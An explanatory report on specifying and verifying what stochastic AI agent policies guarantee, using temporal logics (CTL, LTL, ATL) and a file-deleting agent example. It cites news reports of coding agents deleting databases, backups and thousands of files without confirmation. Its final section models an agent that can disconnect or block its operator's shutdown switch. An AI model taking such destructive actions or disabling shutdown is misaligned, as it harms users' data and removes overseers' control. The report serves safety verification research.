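# Specifying and verifying what a stochastic AI policy guarantees and what it leaves possible

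## How are an agent, its environment and their possible futures modelled?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a system will or can do. In its most automatic form, model checking, an engineer models the system, states a property in a logical language, and runs an algorithm that decides whether the model has the property. The languages are mostly temporal logics, which add words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced one of them, computation tree logic (CTL), in 1981. It treats the future as branching, so a formula can require something to hold in every possible future or in at least one.

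Work on systems that involve chance also began in the 1980s. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), its main aim was to show that randomised algorithms are correct, which had proved hard when several processes ran at once. An AI agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is often random too. A language model samples its output, so it may act differently in two identical situations.

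We need to say exactly what such an agent's policy guarantees and what it leaves possible, and then find out whether that statement is true. Neither task is easy when the agent is a language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. It also notes that checking plans is difficult because they come from a random process and may be open-ended. Before either task is well defined, someone has to write down what the agent can do and what can happen to it.

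### An agent that deletes files

Suppose an agent must delete a batch of old files. The example has four states, and the agent starts in state W, where no backup exists. It can back up first, which works four times in five, or delete at once, which one time in ten destroys a file that somebody needed.

| State | Action | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| W (no backup) | back up | B with probability 0.8, W again with 0.2 |
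| W (no backup) | delete | D with probability 0.9, L with 0.1 |
| B (backed up) | delete | D with probability 1 |
| D (done) | none | stays in D |
| L (data lost) | none | stays in L |

Accidents of this sort have happened. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an account by Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, that an agent on a routine task deleted the company's database and then all the backups without asking for confirmation. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (September 2026) reports a developer's claim, made in a since-deleted Reddit post, that the coding agent Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent treated junctions, which are pointers to files kept elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them. Both stories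 rely on the account of the person who lost the data.

### States, paths and the tree of futures

Removing the probabilities and action names from the table leaves a transition system. It consists of a set of states, a relation that specifies which states can follow which, and a labelling that attaches simple true-or-false facts to each state. Here W can lead to W, B, D or L; B leads only to D; D and L each lead only to themselves. D and L have these loops because, by convention, every state has at least one successor, so that no run ever ends. The labels might be "backed up" for B, "finished" for D and "lost" for L. Logical formulas refer to the labels, so the same formula can apply to a model with four states and to one with four billion.

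The modeller decides what goes into a state, which has to include everything about the present that affects what happens next. W does not record how many backups have already failed, so in the model, the fifth attempt is as likely to work as the first. If backups actually fail because the disk is full, this is wrong, and the modeller can fix it by splitting W into two states, one with a full disk and one without.

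A path is one complete run, written as an infinite sequence of states in which each can follow the one before. From W the paths include

- W, B, D, D, D, … (the backup works, then the deletion)
- W, W, B, D, D, … (one failed backup first)
- W, L, L, L, … (deletion at once, with loss)
- W, W, W, W, … (every backup fails, for ever)

The paths from W form a tree whose root has four branches, to W, B, D and L. The branch to W leads to a copy of the whole tree, which contains another copy, and so on without end. A finite graph thus unfolds into an infinite tree of futures, and CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" refer to the paths through that tree.

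### Actions, chance and policies

The bare transition system combines the agent's decision and chance in a single step. For example, the step from W to B happens only if the agent decides to back up and the backup then works. A Markov decision process (MDP) separates the two. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, defines an MDP as having a finite set of states with one marked as initial, a finite set of actions, a labelling, and a function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. At each step, the agent chooses an available action, and the next state is then drawn at random from the distribution for that state and action. The file table is an MDP once D and L each have a single "stay" action. In machine learning, an MDP usually also has a reward function, which assigns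 a number to each state and action. Rewards are used to train a policy, but verification does not need them, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out.

An MDP on its own does not determine how likely an outcome is, because that also depends on what the agent does. For example, the probability that the file agent loses data is zero if it always waits for a backup and 0.1 if it deletes at once. As Forejt and colleagues state formally, a probability over paths exists only after a policy has settled every choice of action.

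In general, a policy takes the history so far and returns a probability for each available action. A policy is also called a scheduler, strategy, controller or adversary, though "adversary" does not necessarily imply hostile intent. A policy is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and stochastic otherwise. The actions with probability above zero are its support. A policy is memoryless if these probabilities depend only on the current state.

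The rest of this report mostly uses two memoryless policies for the file agent. In W, Policy 1 always backs up, while Policy 2 backs up with probability 0.99 and deletes with probability 0.01. In B, both policies delete because that is the only available action.

With the policy settled, the MDP collapses into a purely random process, the induced Markov chain. To get the probability of moving from state s to state s′, take each action a, multiply the probability that the policy gives it by the probability that the action leads to s′, and add up:

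P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

For Policy 2 the step from W to B therefore has probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and the step from W to L has 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The two chains, side by side:

| Step | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W to B | 0.8 | 0.792 |
| W to W | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| W to D | 0 | 0.009 |
| W to L | 0 | 0.001 |
| B to D | 1 | 1 |
| D to D | 1 | 1 |
| L to L | 1 | 1 |

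In the first two rows the chains hardly differ, but their graphs do, because Policy 2 has an arrow from W to L and Policy 1 does not. Under Policy 1 the state L still exists but cannot be reached from W. The main difficulty that random policies create for statements about all paths is deciding how much an arrow with probability one in a thousand should count.

The probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities. A run that begins W, W, B, D has probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16 under Policy 1 and about 0.157 under Policy 2. For infinite paths, the product for each finite beginning is the probability of the set of all infinite paths that begin that way, and the probabilities of more complicated sets follow from these. For example, the chance of n backup failures in a row under Policy 1 is 0.2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the path on which every backup fails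 has probability zero. Policy 1 therefore finishes the job almost surely, meaning with probability 1, even though the tree contains a branch on which it never does. Data loss under Policy 1 also has probability zero, but for the stronger reason that no branch contains it.

### Memory, and what a language model counts as

Some sensible policies need memory. For example, a policy might attempt a backup up to three times and then give up and delete, so its action in W depends on how many attempts have failed. Forejt and colleagues describe such a finite-memory policy by a finite set of modes, a rule for updating the mode after each step, and a rule that maps the mode and state to a distribution over actions. Here the mode is the number of failures. Pairing the mode with the state keeps the induced chain finite, with W split into four copies. All three attempts fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008,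 and the forced deletion then loses data with probability 0.1, so this policy loses data with probability 0.0008. If a policy uses its entire history without limit, the states of its chain are the histories, and there are infinitely many of them.

Language-model agents are hard to fit into this scheme. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) models such an agent as an MDP in which a state is the interaction history so far and an action is a sequence of tokens, such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call, which the model samples one token at a time. Because the state includes the history, the policy is memoryless by construction. But the history grows at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state and the graph becomes enormous. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the model chooses each action using only the current state of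 a small, fully specified environment, and the researchers fix its random seeds to make the choice deterministic. A computer can build the resulting induced chain, but the agent is much simpler than those people deploy.

Deterministic, memoryless policies are enough to make an outcome as likely or as unlikely as possible, as Gross et al. (2026) remark in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*, so a random policy like Policy 2 isn't needed if that is the only aim. This holds when the agent can see which state it is in, but randomness can help when it can't. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, give a small example with two states that look identical to the agent but require different actions. A memoryless agent that always does the same thing there can get stuck, while one that picks between the two actions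 at random eventually gets through with probability 1. Language models act at random simply because they normally produce text by sampling.

### Choice, chance and ignorance

Some forks in the tree are the agent's choices, some come from the environment, and some exist only because the modeller lacks information. For each fork, the modeller must decide whether to assign probabilities to the successors or leave the fork nondeterministic, which means that several successors are allowed and none has a probability.

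A nondeterministic choice has no probabilities attached to its outcomes, not even equal ones. If we replace the backup's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with a nondeterministic choice between success and failure, we can no longer dismiss an endless run of failures as having probability zero, because nothing in the model implies that a backup ever works. Without a policy, a model checker computes the smallest and largest probability over all ways of making the open choices. For data loss in the file MDP these are 0 and 0.1, and averaging them gives no meaningful probability.

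The agent's choice is nondeterministic until a policy is fixed, and a stochastic policy makes it probabilistic. The environment can be modelled either way. Hardware failures can reasonably be given probabilities, but an attacker's moves cannot, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe security models in which nondeterminism represents whatever the adversary might do. In one early case, researchers computed the best attack on an interface that handles bank-card PINs and found a sequence of calls that its designers had not expected. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol in which computers reach agreement by flipping coins and updating a shared counter. The coin flips are probabilistic, but the order in which the computers reach the counter is nondeterministic because nobody has information about it. If the agent and an opponent both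 have open choices, an MDP no longer suffices and the model becomes a stochastic game, in which each state belongs to one of the players.

Ignorance is different again, because study can reduce it. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a car. Two pushes with the same force will not give it quite the same speed, because the world is partly random. But if its mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, a better scale would remove that uncertainty. Without further information, there are no grounds for calling one mass more probable than another. The usual model is an uncertain MDP, which replaces each exact probability with a set, most often an interval. Policies are then evaluated by their worst case. If past incidents show only that a deletion without backup loses data between 5% and 20% of the time, Policy 2's step from W to L has a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002.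 *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the unknown probabilities as random variables and scores a policy by a measure of risk. This is less pessimistic, but it requires a distribution over the possible values of those probabilities.

*Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism* (2011) treats every kind of nondeterminism as incomplete information about a mechanism, and represents it using probabilities with unknown parameters. This works well enough for the backup service, but poorly for the agent's choice when an engineer has yet to design the policy, because there is then no hidden distribution to discover.

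Leaving out an arrow is a more serious error than getting a probability wrong. If a probability's interval stays above zero, the graph is unchanged, and so is every statement about what can and cannot happen. A missing arrow changes those statements. In the file model, deletion from B always leads to D because the modeller assumed that a backup survives the deletion. At PocketOS, by Crane's account, it did not. A modeller who doubts this assumption can use what Badings and colleagues call a multiple-environment MDP, a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions whose arrows may differ. For the files, the list would contain two MDPs, one with an arrow from B to L and one without. In the first, even Policy 1 can lose the data.

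## How does CTL say that an outcome is guaranteed or possible?

A CTL formula is true or false at a state, depending on the paths that start there. Each temporal operator has two letters. The first is A if every path must meet a condition and E if at least one must. The second letter gives the condition. X requires a property to hold in the next state, F in some state now or later, and G in every state from now on. U ("until") requires one property to hold until another does.

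In the file example, we also use the state names W, B, D and L as labels, so L is true only in the data-loss state. EF L means that at least one path leads to data loss. AG ¬L, where ¬ is "not", means that no path does.

### The language

Gunter (2026), in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, fits the grammar into one line:

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | AX φ | EX φ | A[φ U φ] | E[φ U φ]

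Here p is any label, ∧ is "and", and each φ on the right can be any formula of the language, so formulas can nest. "Or" (∨) and "implies" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way.

A label holds in the states that have it. The temporal operators use paths, and a path from state s is a sequence of states λ₀, λ₁, λ₂, …, with λ₀ = s.

- AX φ holds in s if φ holds in λ₁ on every path from s. EX φ holds if this is so on some path.
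- A[φ U ψ] holds in s if every path from s has a position i where ψ holds, and φ holds at all positions before i. E[φ U ψ] needs only one such path.

Position i can be 0, so "eventually" includes the present. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some position, so a path does not satisfy it if φ holds forever but ψ never holds.

The operators that people use most are abbreviations:

- EF φ = E[true U φ]
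- AF φ = A[true U φ]
- AG φ = ¬EF ¬φ
- EG φ = ¬AF ¬φ

AG φ, which requires φ to hold at every state on every path, is thus true exactly when no path leads to a state where φ fails. Similarly, EG φ is true exactly when it is not inevitable that φ eventually fails. Therefore EF L and AG ¬L always have opposite truth values, as do AF D and EG ¬D.

One path is enough to prove an E formula or refute an A formula. For example, the log of a single run that ends in data loss proves EF L and refutes AG ¬L. Refuting AF D is harder because it requires an infinite path on which D never holds. A log of failed backups isn't enough, however long it is, because the next attempt might succeed.

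### Six formulas for the file agent

The table shows whether six formulas hold at W, first with every action allowed and then under Policy 1, which retries the backup until it works and only then deletes.

| Formula | Plain reading | All actions allowed | Policy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF L | data loss is possible | true | false |
| AG ¬L | data loss never happens | false | true |
| EF D | the job may get done | true | true |
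| AF D | the job is certain to get done | false | false |
| EG ¬D | the job may never get done | true | true |
| AG EF D | whatever happens, the agent can still finish | false | true |

AF D is false under Policy 1 because of the path W, W, W, …, on which every backup fails. That path has probability zero, but CTL does not use probabilities, so the verdict would be the same if backups worked 999 times in 1,000. Other readings of "certain" exclude paths with probability zero, and they matter most for random policies. Policy 2, which deletes without a backup one time in a hundred, has the same arrows as the unrestricted model, so all its verdicts match the "all actions" column.

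EF L also doesn't distinguish the agent's part in a loss from the part played by chance. In the unrestricted model, a loss requires both a rash choice by the agent and bad luck afterwards, and CTL's path quantifiers cover choices and chance together. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) separates the agent's choices from chance.

We evaluate a nested formula from the inside out. For AG EF D with all actions allowed, we first find the states where EF D holds. These are W, B and D, but not L, which leads only to itself. We then check whether every state the agent can reach from W is one of these. The agent can reach L, which is not, so the formula is false. Under Policy 1 the agent never reaches L, and the formula is true.

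The order of the letters matters. EF AG D means that some path leads to a state from which the job stays done, and it is true in both columns. AG AF D means that completion is inevitable from every reachable state. It is false in both columns because completion isn't inevitable even at the start.

"Until" is useful for rules about order, such as a rule that the agent never deletes anything before it has a backup. ¬E[¬B U (D ∨ L)] fits this rule better than A[¬(D ∨ L) U B]. The first formula means that no path reaches a deletion without passing through B, and it is true under Policy 1 and false in the unrestricted model. The second means that no deletion happens until the backup exists, but it also requires the backup to succeed eventually on every path, so Policy 1 violates it.

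### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Planning researchers needed the same distinctions for a different purpose, which was to find a policy instead of checking one. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, consider domains where actions have nondeterministic outcomes. They distinguish three kinds of plan, and each kind corresponds to a CTL formula about the graph that remains once the agent follows the plan:

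- A weak plan has some chance of success: EF goal.
- A strong plan is certain to succeed: AF goal.
- A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. It may repeat itself, but at every point it can still terminate, and it terminates only at the goal: AG EF goal.

The formula for strong cyclic plans assumes that a finished plan, like the file agent in D, stays at the goal. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Daniele, Traverso and Vardi, 1999) first expressed strong cyclic planning in temporal logic and gave an algorithm that returns a strong cyclic plan whenever one exists. Cimatti and colleagues built algorithms for all three kinds of plan into a planner called MBP.

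If the file agent deletes at once, its plan is weak, because the agent may reach D but may also reach L and be stuck there. If the agent retries the backup until the backup succeeds, its plan is strong cyclic, because D remains reachable after any number of failures.

No strong plan exists for this task, because every plan, with or without memory, has a path that never reaches D. If every backup fails, the plan either deletes without a backup at some point, which may lead to L, or keeps the agent in W forever.

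We can therefore choose which kind of failure to accept. Policy 1 satisfies AG ¬L, but it may run forever. The plan from the previous section that deletes anyway after three failed backups satisfies AF (D ∨ L), so it always ends, but it may lose data. A plan with both properties would satisfy AF D, and no plan does. Deleting at once is 125 times as likely to lose data as the three-attempt plan, but both are in the same class in CTL because both are weak and neither is strong cyclic.

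Evaluating AF goal on the unrestricted model is the wrong test for whether a strong plan exists. In that model, A covers the agent's choices as well as the outcomes, so AF goal means that the agent succeeds even if it chooses as badly as possible. A strong plan exists if at least one policy succeeds whatever the outcomes, and CTL can check this only after someone has proposed a policy.

*The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) illustrates the case for strong cyclic plans with a robot that picks up an object and may drop it. No plan can guarantee success, because the object might slip every time, and a weak plan relies on the object never slipping at the wrong moment. The strong cyclic plan "pick it up until you succeed" fails only if the action fails forever, a risk that Pistore and Vardi regard as usually acceptable. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina describe strong cyclic plans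 as arguably the standard notion of a solution in this branch of planning. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) notes that such plans reach the goal with probability 1 if every outcome has a positive probability, even if that probability is unknown.

Pistore and Vardi also asked whether there are further grades between "some path" and "every path". They imagine two players who take turns deciding how the actions turn out. Player A wants the plan to fail and player E wants it to succeed. Each turn lasts a finite number of steps, except the last, which goes on forever. If only A plays, a plan must be strong to succeed, and if only E plays, a weak plan is enough. If A plays first and then hands over to E, the plans that succeed are the strong cyclic ones. In the file example, A can make a million backups fail but must then hand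 over to E, who makes the next one work.

Pistore and Vardi prove that the infinitely many possible turn orders reduce to eight distinct ones. For the goal of reaching some state, only three remain, so the planners' three categories are complete for such goals. If E moves first, E can go straight to the goal whenever any path leads there, and later turns don't matter. If A moves first and E second, the plan succeeds when the goal is still reachable whatever A has done. If E never moves, the plan has to reach the goal against every move A could make.

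### What a logic of single paths cannot express

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has X, F, G and U but no A or E. An LTL formula is true or false of a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if every path of the system does. For many specifications, the choice between LTL and CTL therefore makes no difference. For example, F D in LTL means the same as AF D in CTL, and G ¬L means the same as AG ¬L.

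Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, addressed a confusion he had noticed in a seminar. A later note on the paper traces the confusion to two meanings of "not always". "It doesn't always rain" is about the one future that will actually occur, and means that the rain will stop at some point. "The program doesn't always produce the right answer" is about several possible futures, and means that the program might produce a wrong answer.

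AG EF D belongs with the program sentence, and no LTL formula can replace it. To prove this, suppose that some LTL formula φ is true of a system exactly when AG EF D is. Policy 1 satisfies AG EF D, so φ is true of all its paths, including W, W, W, …. If the backup service breaks completely, the only arrow from W leads back to W, and the system's only path is W, W, W, …. Since φ is true of that path, the broken system satisfies φ. But it does not satisfy AG EF D, because it cannot reach D, so no such φ exists.

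The argument works because removing paths can eliminate a possibility but never makes a true LTL property false. The same two systems show that EF D is not expressible in LTL either. Lamport's proof had the same structure, but Emerson and Halpern (1986) objected in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* that his sets of paths could not come from a transition system. They repeated the proof with a two-state graph that avoids the problem.

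Every LTL property of Policy 1 that refers only to our four labels is therefore also true of the system whose backups can never work, so we can't use such a property to rule out that useless system without also ruling out Policy 1.

But engineers often want properties to still hold when paths are removed. Choosing a deterministic policy for an MDP removes arrows from its graph. If the unrestricted model satisfies an LTL property, every policy does too, so engineers don't need to check each one. Possibilities, however, may be lost under a particular policy. For example, EF D is true in the unrestricted file model but false for an agent that keeps trying a broken backup service.

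*Proving What's Possible* (February 2026), a post by formal methods consultant Hillel Wayne in his newsletter Computer Things, describes an indirect way to check simple possibilities. To find out whether an agent can reach L, you ask the model checker to verify that it never does. If the check fails, the counterexample is a path to L, which proves EF L.

Wayne remarks that this doesn't work for "always possible", which we can also prove. Suppose AG EF D were true exactly when some LTL formula ψ fails on at least one path. Policy 1 satisfies AG EF D, so it has a path on which ψ fails. The unrestricted model also contains that path, so AG EF D should be true there too. But it is false, because the unrestricted model also contains a path to L. AG EF D can thus change from true to false when paths are removed or when they are added, so neither the success nor the failure of an LTL check can express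 it.

### What CTL cannot express

CTL also cannot express some properties that LTL can. The best-known example is the LTL formula FG p, which means that on every path, p eventually becomes true and stays true.

Every path under Policy 1 satisfies FG ¬B, which means that from some point on, the agent is never in state B. If a backup works, the agent passes through B once and then stays in D. If no backup ever works, it never enters B.

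The obvious CTL translation, AF AG ¬B, is false because it requires every path to reach a state from which B is no longer reachable. The path W, W, W, … never reaches such a state, since at every step the next backup could still succeed. FG ¬B requires only that the path itself eventually stay out of B, not that every branch off it does too.

This rules out only one translation, but Emerson and Halpern show that no CTL formula expresses "some path returns to p infinitely often". For each number i, they construct two systems. In one, some path returns to p infinitely often, and in the other, every path visits p only finitely often. They then prove that every CTL formula of length i or less has the same truth value in both systems. Since every CTL formula has a finite length, none can express the property. CTL also cannot express the property's negation, "every path eventually leaves p for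 good", because negating a formula for that would give a formula for the original property.

The gap matters in practice because assumptions of fairness have this form. A fairness assumption excludes runs in which something keeps getting a chance and never takes it. Lamport's example was a scheduler for several processes, which should not pass over a process for ever if that process is ready to run infinitely often. For the file agent, the corresponding assumption is FG ¬W ∨ F B: either the agent eventually leaves W for good, or some backup works. The LTL formula

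(FG ¬W ∨ F B) → F D

is true of every path under Policy 1. On the path where every backup fails, the assumption is false, so the path does not count against the conclusion. This is a precise way to state that the agent finishes unless backups fail for ever, and it needs no probabilities.

Emerson and Halpern compared CTL and LTL using a larger language, CTL*, which has two kinds of formula. Path formulas are true or false of a path, and they can combine X, F, G and U freely, as in LTL. State formulas are true or false at a state, and putting A or E in front of any path formula makes a state formula. CTL is the part of CTL* in which every X, F, G or U has its own A or E directly before it. An LTL formula φ becomes the CTL* formula Aφ.

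| Property | CTL | LTL | CTL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| data loss never happens | AG ¬L | G ¬L | AG ¬L |
| the job is certain to get done | AF D | F D | AF D |
| the agent can always still finish | AG EF D | none | AG EF D |
| the agent eventually leaves B for good | none | FG ¬B | A FG ¬B |
| some path returns to B infinitely often | none | none | E GF B |

LTL has no formula for the property in the bottom row, although a failed check of FG ¬B would establish it.

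### Is possibility worth specifying?

In the 1980 paper, Lamport called it misguided to think that a more expressive system is always better. He thought the ideal logic could express all the relevant properties of a model and none of the irrelevant ones. The dispute that followed was therefore largely about whether possibility is relevant.

Lamport's choice between branching and linear time depended on where the nondeterminism comes from. In automata theory, a nondeterministic machine follows all its options at once and succeeds if any of them does. We therefore need to state that some computation succeeds, which requires branching time. In a model of concurrent programs, nondeterminism represents the unknown order of their steps. Only one order will occur, and the programs must work correctly whichever it is. Lamport recommended linear time for this case, for two reasons. His branching logic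 could not express fairness, and it did not support an argument he used constantly, that if p cannot stay false forever, it must eventually become true. The argument relies on the principle that p is either eventually true or always false. This principle holds on any single path, but p need not be either eventually true on all paths or always false on all paths.

Emerson and Halpern accepted Lamport's theorems but rejected his conclusion. They rightly argued that he had compared two particular languages, and that the limits of one small branching logic are not evidence against branching time in general. The branching-time logic CTL* can express both his fairness condition and his principle, which it writes as A(F p ∨ G ¬p), with a single A in front of the whole disjunction.

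They also agreed with him about a large class of cases. Someone verifying an existing program usually cares about what holds on all paths, and linear time is simpler and generally adequate for that. But they saw two drawbacks to linear time. If a program is wrong, we should be able to state that some execution violates the property, and LTL has no formula for that. LTL also can't express specifications that require alternatives to exist.

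Their example is a process that serves a computer terminal. The user may or may not type a character, so the process must be able to wait for ever, and it must also be able to receive a character and start handling it. In LTL we can require that the process either waits for ever or eventually starts handling a character. But a degenerate program in which a character always arrives satisfies this, even though it can't wait for ever. To require that both outcomes are possible, we have to add the CTL formulas EG waiting and EF handling.

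Such degenerate solutions are a particular danger when a computer constructs the program from the specification. *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982) had used CTL this way from the start. Training a policy to meet a specification is more like constructing a program than verifying a finished one. If the specification is only AG ¬L, for example, a file agent that never does anything satisfies it. Adding AG EF D rules that agent out.

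If the model has a label for "attempting a backup", LTL can exclude the idle agent by requiring that every run either finishes or contains infinitely many attempts. The agent with the broken backup service still meets this requirement, because it keeps attempting forever even though it cannot succeed. An engineer working in LTL would treat a working backup service as an assumption about the environment, and would have to check separately that the model allows it.

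Lamport later proposed something similar himself. *Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) starts by asking why anyone would prove that a user can press the q key and that a q can then appear on the screen. We already know that the user can press the key. We want the system to display a q only if someone types one, and to display one whenever someone does. Both of these are linear-time properties. But a proof is about a mathematical model of the system, and the model can be wrong. If nobody can press q in the model, both properties hold trivially. Lamport therefore values proofs of possibility as a sanity check on the model, especially for events that the real system cannot prevent.

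He also gave a method for proving such properties within linear time. No single LTL formula means "always possibly p" in all systems, but for any given system we can state the claim precisely as "every finite beginning of an allowed run has some allowed continuation in which p happens." To prove it, we choose a particular way of continuing, show that the system can adopt it after any finite beginning, and show that it always leads to p.

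In Lamport's example, two numbers x and y start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by 1 in either direction. Many runs never reach y = 17, but it always remains possible, because from any point we can move x back to 0 and then move y to 17. For Policy 1 the continuation is simpler, because the next backup works and the deletion follows. The method proves that an outcome is possible by proving that one chosen continuation guarantees it, and the person doing the proof has to find that continuation.

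Wayne's experience supports the modest view of possibility as a check on models. In the February post he calls possibility properties generally less useful than the properties "something bad can't happen" and "something good will happen". He mainly uses them to catch specifications that hold trivially. For example, a model checker might confirm that a worker in the "Retry" state always leaves it eventually, but that is reassuring only if the worker can reach "Retry". He also suspects that his judgement may be circular, because his tools can't verify possibility properties directly and so he isn't used to noticing them.

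One of those tools is TLA+, a specification language that Lamport built on his own linear-time logic. It attracted attention in September 2026, after Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, mentioned that Anthropic's Opus model had used it to find race conditions (bugs that depend on the timing of concurrent steps). In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (September 2026) responded to people who thought formal methods would now solve the problems of software written by agents. He pointed out that a tool can verify only properties that somebody has written down, and that many important properties have no known formal definition. TLA+ has a further limit: it can check only properties that have to be true of every individual run, which excludes EF properties such as "this game is winnable".

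It also excludes properties that compare runs with one another, which Wayne calls hyperproperties, such as the requirement that a phone never use more power in energy-saving mode than it would for the same actions in normal mode. Users can work around some of these limits, for instance by storing a run's history in an extra variable or by running two copies of a system side by side and comparing them.

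Wayne classes all statistical properties, such as a limit on 95th-percentile response time, as hyperproperties. "At most one run in a thousand loses data" is also a statistical property, and neither CTL nor TLA+ can express it. For example, the CTL formula EF L is true whether the agent loses data on one run in ten or one in a billion.

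## Whose choices does a guarantee range over?

CTL's "some path" does not specify whose choices produce the path. For example, we might try to express the requirement that people can always switch an AI agent off as AG EF off, which means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a state where the agent is off. This formula is true even if only the agent could choose that path.

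### The operator and the switch

Suppose an operator supervises an agent and has a switch that cuts the agent's power. At each step, the operator and the agent move at the same time.

| State | Operator | Agent | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (running, switch connected) | press | any move | O |
| R | wait | work | R |
| R | wait | disconnect the switch | N |
| N (running, switch disconnected) | any move | work | N |
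| N | any move | shut itself down | O |
| O (off) | any move | any move | O |

AG EF off is true at R because a path leads to O from all three states. It is true even though the operator no longer has any influence in N, where the path exists only because the agent might shut itself down.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) separates these cases. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, published in 2002, replaced A and E with a quantifier that names players. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off means that the operator has a strategy that leads to shutdown whatever the agent does. It is true at R and false at N. The property we want is probably

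AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off

which means that in every reachable state, the operator can still force a shutdown. It is false at R because the agent can disconnect the switch, and it becomes true if we remove that move from the game. An engineer who needs the switch to work at once can replace F with X.

The AG in front is essential. If we replace it with ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G, the resulting formula, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off, is true at R even in the original game, because the operator can press the switch immediately. It means only that the operator has some way to avoid losing control, and here the only way is to shut the agent down before it does anything.

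This gap arose in the verification of a real multiprocessor computer, Gigamax. Alur and colleagues discuss its protocol for keeping the processors' copies of memory consistent, which must never permanently block a processor from a memory cell. The CTL specification required that, from every state, some path leads to a read and some path leads to a write. This shows only that the processor can get access if all the others cooperate, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". The ATL version requires "adversarial possibility", where the processor can get access whatever the others do.

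### How ATL defines a strategy

An ATL model is a concurrent game structure with a finite set of players, a finite set of labelled states and, for each player in each state, a finite set of available moves. A transition function gives exactly one next state for each combination of moves, so the modeller has to add a player to decide anything left to chance or to the environment.

A strategy for a player maps each finite history of states to one of that player's moves. If every player in a group A adopts a strategy, some paths remain possible, depending on what everyone else does. These paths are the outcomes. At a state q:

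- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ holds if the players in A have strategies such that φ holds in the next state of every outcome from q.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ holds if they have strategies such that φ holds at every position of every outcome.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) holds if they have strategies such that every outcome reaches ψ, and φ holds until then.

CTL's quantifiers are the two extreme cases of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. If A contains all the players, together they can choose any path through the system, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on some path". If A is empty, nobody's choices are fixed, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on all paths".

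The strategy comes before the outcomes in the definition, so the opponents can play as if they knew the strategy in advance. Suppose an operator can shut an agent down with either of two switches, but at each step the agent can block one switch at the same moment as the operator presses one. Any fixed plan of presses fails against an agent that happens to block the pressed switch every time, so the operator can't force a shutdown. But the agent can't guarantee that it stays on either, because any fixed plan of blocking fails against an operator who presses the other switch. Alur and colleagues point out that both sides can lack a guarantee only when players move simultaneously. In games where players take turns, either a group can enforce an outcome or the remaining players can prevent it.

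ATL opponents can also be implausibly stubborn. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a train asks a controller for permission to enter a crossing. The train cannot ensure that it gets in, because the controller may refuse for ever. The train can ensure this if we assume that a controller who receives infinitely many requests eventually grants one. A weaker assumption, that the controller cannot ignore a request that stays pending for ever, isn't enough, because the controller can refuse each request and wait for the next.

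### This policy, some policy, every policy

When people say "the agent guarantees p", they may mean that the policy in use guarantees p, that some policy would, or that every policy does. To compare these claims, we treat the file agent's task as a game in which the agent chooses actions and a hostile environment chooses their outcomes. Policy 1 retries the backup until it works and then deletes.

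| Property | Policy 1 guarantees it | Some policy guarantees it | Every policy guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| no data loss | yes | yes | no |
| the job gets done | no | no | no |
| the run ends, in D or L | no | yes | no |
| no data loss once a backup exists | yes | yes | yes |

We check the left column by applying CTL's A to the graph that remains once the policy is fixed, and the right column by applying it to the unrestricted graph. The middle column requires ATL. For example, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F D is true exactly when the task has a strong plan.

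A proof in the middle column gives no assurance about a deployed agent, which may be following some other policy. A proof about the current policy has to be repeated when the developer retrains the model. Guarantees in the right column still hold after retraining, but they are few and mostly reflect restrictions built into the environment.

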